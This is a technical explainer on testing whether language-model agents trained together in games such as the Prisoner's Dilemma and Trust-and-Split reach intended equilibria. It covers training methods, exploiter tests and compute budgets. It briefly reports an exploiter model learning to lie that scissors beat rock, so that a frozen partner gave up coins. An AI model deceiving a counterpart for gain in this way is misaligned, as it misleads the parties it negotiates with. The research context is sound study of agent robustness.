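When the agents are language models, a tester still has to check whether they are at an equilibrium, whether it is the intended one, and how often training reaches it, but the checks take more compute and cover a smaller share of the possible deviations. Each action is a piece of text, so there are too many possible deviations to list. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, which allows about 10^271 different 50-token messages. Training an exploiter means fine-tuning another language model.

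A language model also starts with social habits learned from human text and its earlier training, whereas an untrained network has no preference between stag and hare. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that normally leave the model's output unchanged at first. All runs with the same model and prompt then start from the same joint policy, and a new seed changes only the noise in training. To vary the starting policy, a tester has to change the model or the prompt.

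### Three games and a drift towards greed

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of small open models on three games in which individual and joint interests conflict. One is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The prompt calls the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so that the models can't rely on what they have read about it.

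Split No-Comm is a bargaining game without messages. In each round, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and the values differ between agents for at least one kind of item. Both agents see all the values. Each agent proposes how many of each kind to keep. If the proposals p₁ and p₂ for the hats add up to more than ten, agent 1 gets 10p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of them, so an agent always gets more by asking for more.

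In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. Both see the hands and proposals before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

The rules imply these average payoffs per round:

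| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy agent against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 55 | 0 |

The last two figures for Trust-and-Split assume that the greedy agent also lies about its hand. If it is honest but still claims every coin, it earns 52.5 and the cooperator earns 25. In a single round, no proposal earns more than the greedy one, whatever the partner does, so both agents playing greedily is an equilibrium of all three games.

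Piche and colleagues trained the models with a multi-agent version of GRPO, a standard fine-tuning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. In a long game almost every history is a new prompt, so they compared whole games instead. They played K games with the same random hands or values, and scored an agent's action in round t of game m by

$$A_t^{(m)} = G_t^{(m)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{n \ne m} G_t^{(n)}$$

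where G is the agent's discounted return from that round on. The score, called an advantage, is positive if the game went better from there than the others did. Each agent ignores that its partner is learning, so this is plain policy gradient for language models.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended at greedy payoffs in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. The payoff curves are enough to tell whether training reached the intended outcome, because cooperation and greed have very different payoffs. They are also good evidence that the agents reached an equilibrium, since greed is a best response to greed.

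### Advantage Alignment

To change where training ends, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and co-authors had developed for small networks. It is a kind of peer-learning correction. An older method of this kind, LOLA, needs computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment only changes the score that agent 1 gets for its action in round t:

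$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ is a discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the earlier rounds went for agent 1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma settings are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose agent 1 cooperates in round 2, which gives it an advantage of −0.5 and its partner an advantage of 2. If agent 1's advantage in round 1 was 1, the score for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.31, and training makes cooperation more likely. With a round 1 advantage of −1, the score would be −1.31, and training would make cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help a partner after good rounds and to stop after bad ones. If β is too large, the rule can start to reward bad results, because two negative advantages have a positive product.

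Training requires access to both agents' rewards, but running the finished policies does not. In half the training games, the agent played against earlier versions of itself. Without these games, agents trained in Split No-Comm learned to play greedily.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way with eight seeds per game, then paired the results with cooperative and greedy agents. From these pairings one can work out what a few particular deviations would gain:

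| Game | Policy of both agents | Return to each | Deviation | Deviator's return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Always cooperate | 127.5 | greedy | 141.7 | 14.2 |
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | greedy | 86.5 | −23.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained to maximise joint reward | 49.9 | greedy | 50.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | greedy | 30.0 | −11.6 |
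| Trust-and-Split | Greedy | 27.5 | Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | −1.3 |

In the third row, the greedy agent gains only 0.7 per round, but its cooperative partner's return falls from 49.9 to 17.5. A tester who looked only at deviation gains might call that pair an approximate equilibrium and miss how much a greedy agent can lower its partner's return.

The returns of 109.8 and 41.6 show mostly cooperative play, but they average two kinds of run. In Trust-and-Split, six seeds learned to cooperate and two ended at greedy payoffs. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. With six of eight seeds succeeding, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 41% to 93%.

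The two failed runs may not have reached an equilibrium. Piche and colleagues report that in failed runs, the token probabilities computed during play came to differ from those computed during training. This corrupted the updates, and the models often stopped following the required format. The success rate also comes from a single model, Qwen, with settings tuned for it. When they trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, training broke down on all three seeds.

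### A new learner against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues also ran the exploiter procedure described earlier, using GRPO to train a new Qwen model against a frozen partner. Compute figures are in hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Frozen agent | Seeds | H100-hours per seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 3 | 56 | learner exploits it after about 50 updates |
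| GPT-5 nano, low reasoning effort | 1 | 56, plus about $300 in fees | learner exploits it after about 150 updates |
| Advantage Alignment agent | 8 | 12 | learner cooperates |

Against GPT-OSS-120B, the learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. Both commercial-scale models ran at low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold at higher effort.

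This test is relevant to the equilibrium question, and the result for Advantage Alignment is encouraging. However, the test mainly compares the learner's reward with the frozen partner's, while the gain from deviating is the difference between the learner's reward and that of the policy it replaced. A learner could earn more than that policy while earning less than its partner, or the reverse.

The Advantage Alignment agents' results are also averaged over eight seeds, which may include failed runs, so a tester should report each frozen agent's results separately.

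A thorough exploiter should find a small gain even against perfect tit-for-tat, because the games last exactly ten rounds and a greedy move in the last round can't be punished. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gain is 2 points, or 0.2 per round, and an exploiter that misses it may miss others. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with random game lengths, which suggests that their agents weren't using the fixed ending.

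Piche and colleagues always paired agents with the same seed number, so their tests don't show whether the successful seeds share a convention. Checking this through cross-play between the six cooperative runs would require only evaluation games.

### Quantal response equilibrium in DICE

Two 2026 proposals build equilibrium ideas into training itself. *DICE* aims at a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. Agent i's policy after history h is

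$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_i(h,a)/\alpha_i(h)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_i(h,a')/\alpha_i(h)\big)}$$

where Q_i(h, a) is the return agent i can expect after action a, given everyone's policies. The temperature α sets how random the agent is, and *DICE* lets it vary between agents and situations. A joint policy is an equilibrium in this sense if every agent's policy satisfies the formula at once.

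A high enough temperature has the advantage of leaving only one such equilibrium. *DICE* illustrates this with a game in which two agents earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. The game has three equilibria below a temperature of about 0.261 and only one above it. Just above the threshold, each agent chooses L about 97.5% of the time and could gain 0.024 by always choosing it, so the agents are only in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

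A unique equilibrium may not be the intended one. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the equilibrium in which both agents usually hunt stag disappears once the temperature passes about 0.28. At 0.3, in the only remaining equilibrium, both agents hunt hare more than 99.99% of the time. If the designers wanted the agents to hunt stag, training that reliably found this equilibrium would consistently produce the wrong behavior.

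The uniqueness theorem requires the lowest temperature to exceed a constant that measures how strongly the agents' incentives affect one another. According to *DICE*, this constant is zero in fully cooperative games. That can't be right in general, because the agents in the L-and-R game always receive the same payoff as each other and still have three equilibria at low temperatures.

*DICE* checks the condition directly in only one environment, a text version of Hanabi. There the language models are frozen, and a small added network learns to choose high-level actions and text-generation settings. For larger tasks, *DICE* tracks how far the policies drift during training, but states that small drift does not prove that there is a unique equilibrium.

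*DICE* has a measure that resembles a deviation gain, the Average Best-Response gap. For each situation visited in training, a learned critic estimates the value of the best action and of the action taken, and the measure averages the differences. It covers changes to one action at a time and relies on the critic's estimates. *DICE* treats it as an upper bound on the true gap only if the critic has converged and the data cover at least 80% of reachable situations, which would be hard to achieve in free conversation.

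Most of the other results are task scores. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks with one attempt per problem, the coordinated agents averaged 79.8%, compared with 78.5% for three agents with fixed settings. The method therefore helps somewhat, but these scores don't show whether any agent could gain by changing only its own strategy.

*DICE* also reports cross-play results in Overcooked, where its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter agents scored 114.4 with their own partners and 114.9 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 182.7 and 144.0. The *DICE* agents' scores differed less between the two kinds of partner, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher in both cases.

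Models that never trained together may already share some conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, mixed teams scored between the two, whereas the scores of the self-play agents described earlier collapsed in cross-play. Joint training could destroy this compatibility, so testers should measure cross-play before and after training.

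### Penalties in Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, add penalties to the reward instead:

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e e(\pi) - \lambda_c c(\pi) - \lambda_x x(\pi)$$

Here u is the agent's payoff, e is meant to measure exploitability, c collusion, and x harm such as lost welfare. The λ weights differ from game to game. The method does not define its own solution concept, but Arumugam and colleagues argue that reducing e moves the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, provided the opponents used to measure e cover the possible attacks.

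Those opponents are a few fixed scripts, so e does not measure how much a player could gain by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one script always defects and another alternates between cooperating and defecting. The reported scores appear to be the opponent's lead over the agent, since one model scores 5.000 and the printed definition allows at most 2. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat loses the first of eight rounds, which gives the defector a lead of 5/8 = 0.625 per round. An agent that always defected would give the defector no lead, so the penalty favours permanent defection over tit-for-tat.

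In Kuhn poker, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5-4B both reached a score of zero against two scripted opponents. That does not establish equilibrium play, and the game is small enough to compute the true figure using an exact best response. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies exact best responses to game-playing algorithms found with the help of language models, and warns that brittle agents can score well against fixed opponents. A tester could compute an exact best response to a language model in Kuhn poker by recording its action probabilities in every situation, if its play does not depend on earlier hands.

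It is also unclear whether the penalties affected training. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the compared games from each game's reward, so a penalty shared by all of them cancels out. If two games have rewards of 3 and 1 and both carry a penalty of 2, the rewards become 1 and −1, but the differences from the average are still +1 and −1. Arumugam and colleagues recognise the problem and say they compute the exploitability penalty separately for each game, but their printed algorithm computes one penalty and applies it to every game.

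The experiments took about 116 GPU-hours in total. They used a single fixed pair of random seeds, so the results can't show how often training succeeds. Qwen's score in Kuhn poker was zero after 75 steps but 0.847 at the end of training, so it didn't stay at the selected policy. The agent trains only against scripted opponents, so the experiments don't test whether two learners would reach an equilibrium together.

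### A check covers only the prompts it sampled

A language model's policy depends on its prompt, so a new description of the same game can produce a new joint policy. *DICE* describes small prompt changes that push a system into completely different joint behaviour. Piche and colleagues found that behaviour could depend on the format they used to ask for an action, and kept to one that worked.

Agents that are in equilibrium under one labelling of the actions may not be under another. Suppose two agents have learned to play A first and then copy each other's last letter. If A means cooperate, this is tit-for-tat, which is a Nash equilibrium in the indefinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. If the tester swaps the labels and the agents keep following the letters, both defect in every round and earn 10 each. Either could earn 27 by cooperating throughout, because the partner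 would start copying it after one round. The swap raises the deviation gain from 0 to 17, although the game is the same.

A tester should therefore swap the labels, reorder the payoffs and paraphrase the rules, then repeat the behavioural tests. If 20 paraphrases drawn at random from some source all pass, up to 14% of that source's paraphrases could still fail, at 95% confidence. This limit does not cover prompts from elsewhere, such as the private instructions a customer gives a negotiating agent. The two agents may also get different prompts, and 20 versions for each make 400 combinations.

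An exploiter trained under one prompt may fail under another only because the wording is unfamiliar. To measure deviation gains under a new prompt, the tester has to train at least some exploiters on that prompt.

### A budget for two agents

Suppose a developer wants to test two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Trust-and-Split. The target is an average return of at least 40 per round, with neither copy able to gain more than 1 per round by deviating. That tolerance allows for greed in the last of the ten rounds, which gains at most 5, or 0.5 per round on average.

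The budget assumes that a training run takes 48 H100-hours and an exploiter takes 12, as Piche and colleagues report. It also assumes that one H100 can run 1,000 evaluation games an hour and that at least five runs succeed.

| Task | Amount | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agents | 20 runs | 960 |
| Classify the outcomes | 500 games per run | 10 |
| Train exploiters | 3 against each of 5 successful runs | 180 |
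| Measure the gains | 11,000 games for each of the 5 | 55 |
| Look for a planted weakness | 5 exploiters | 60 |
| Test paraphrases | 20 prompts, 250 games each, for the 5 runs | 25 |
| Train exploiters on new prompts | 5 exploiters | 60 |
| Cross-play and forced greed | 10,000 games | 10 |
| **Total** | | **1,360** |

At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this costs about $4,100. Training accounts for 70% of the cost, so a developer who already has the 20 runs needs only 400 more hours.

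A cooperating agent earns 100 or 0 in a round depending on its hand, so if hands are independent, its average over a ten-round game has a standard deviation of about 16. The tester plays 1,000 games with each of the three exploiters to choose the best, then 4,000 new games with the best one and 4,000 with the current policy. The standard error of the measured gain is then about 0.35, which is small enough to detect a gain of 1.

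If 15 of the 20 runs succeed, the interval for the success rate is 53% to 89%. If all five exploiters find the planted weakness, the true chance that an exploiter finds it could still be as low as 55%.

The least certain assumption is that 12 hours are enough to train an exploiter. If each of the 25 exploiters needs 56 hours, the time needed against GPT-OSS-120B, the total rises to 2,460 hours. Two models with separate weights would also need separate exploiters for each role. Gains found by 12-hour exploiters should not be compared with gains found by 56-hour exploiters. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses the best of several trained exploiters to estimate NashConv in large games with hidden information, treats its figures as comparable only between methods tested with the same search budget.
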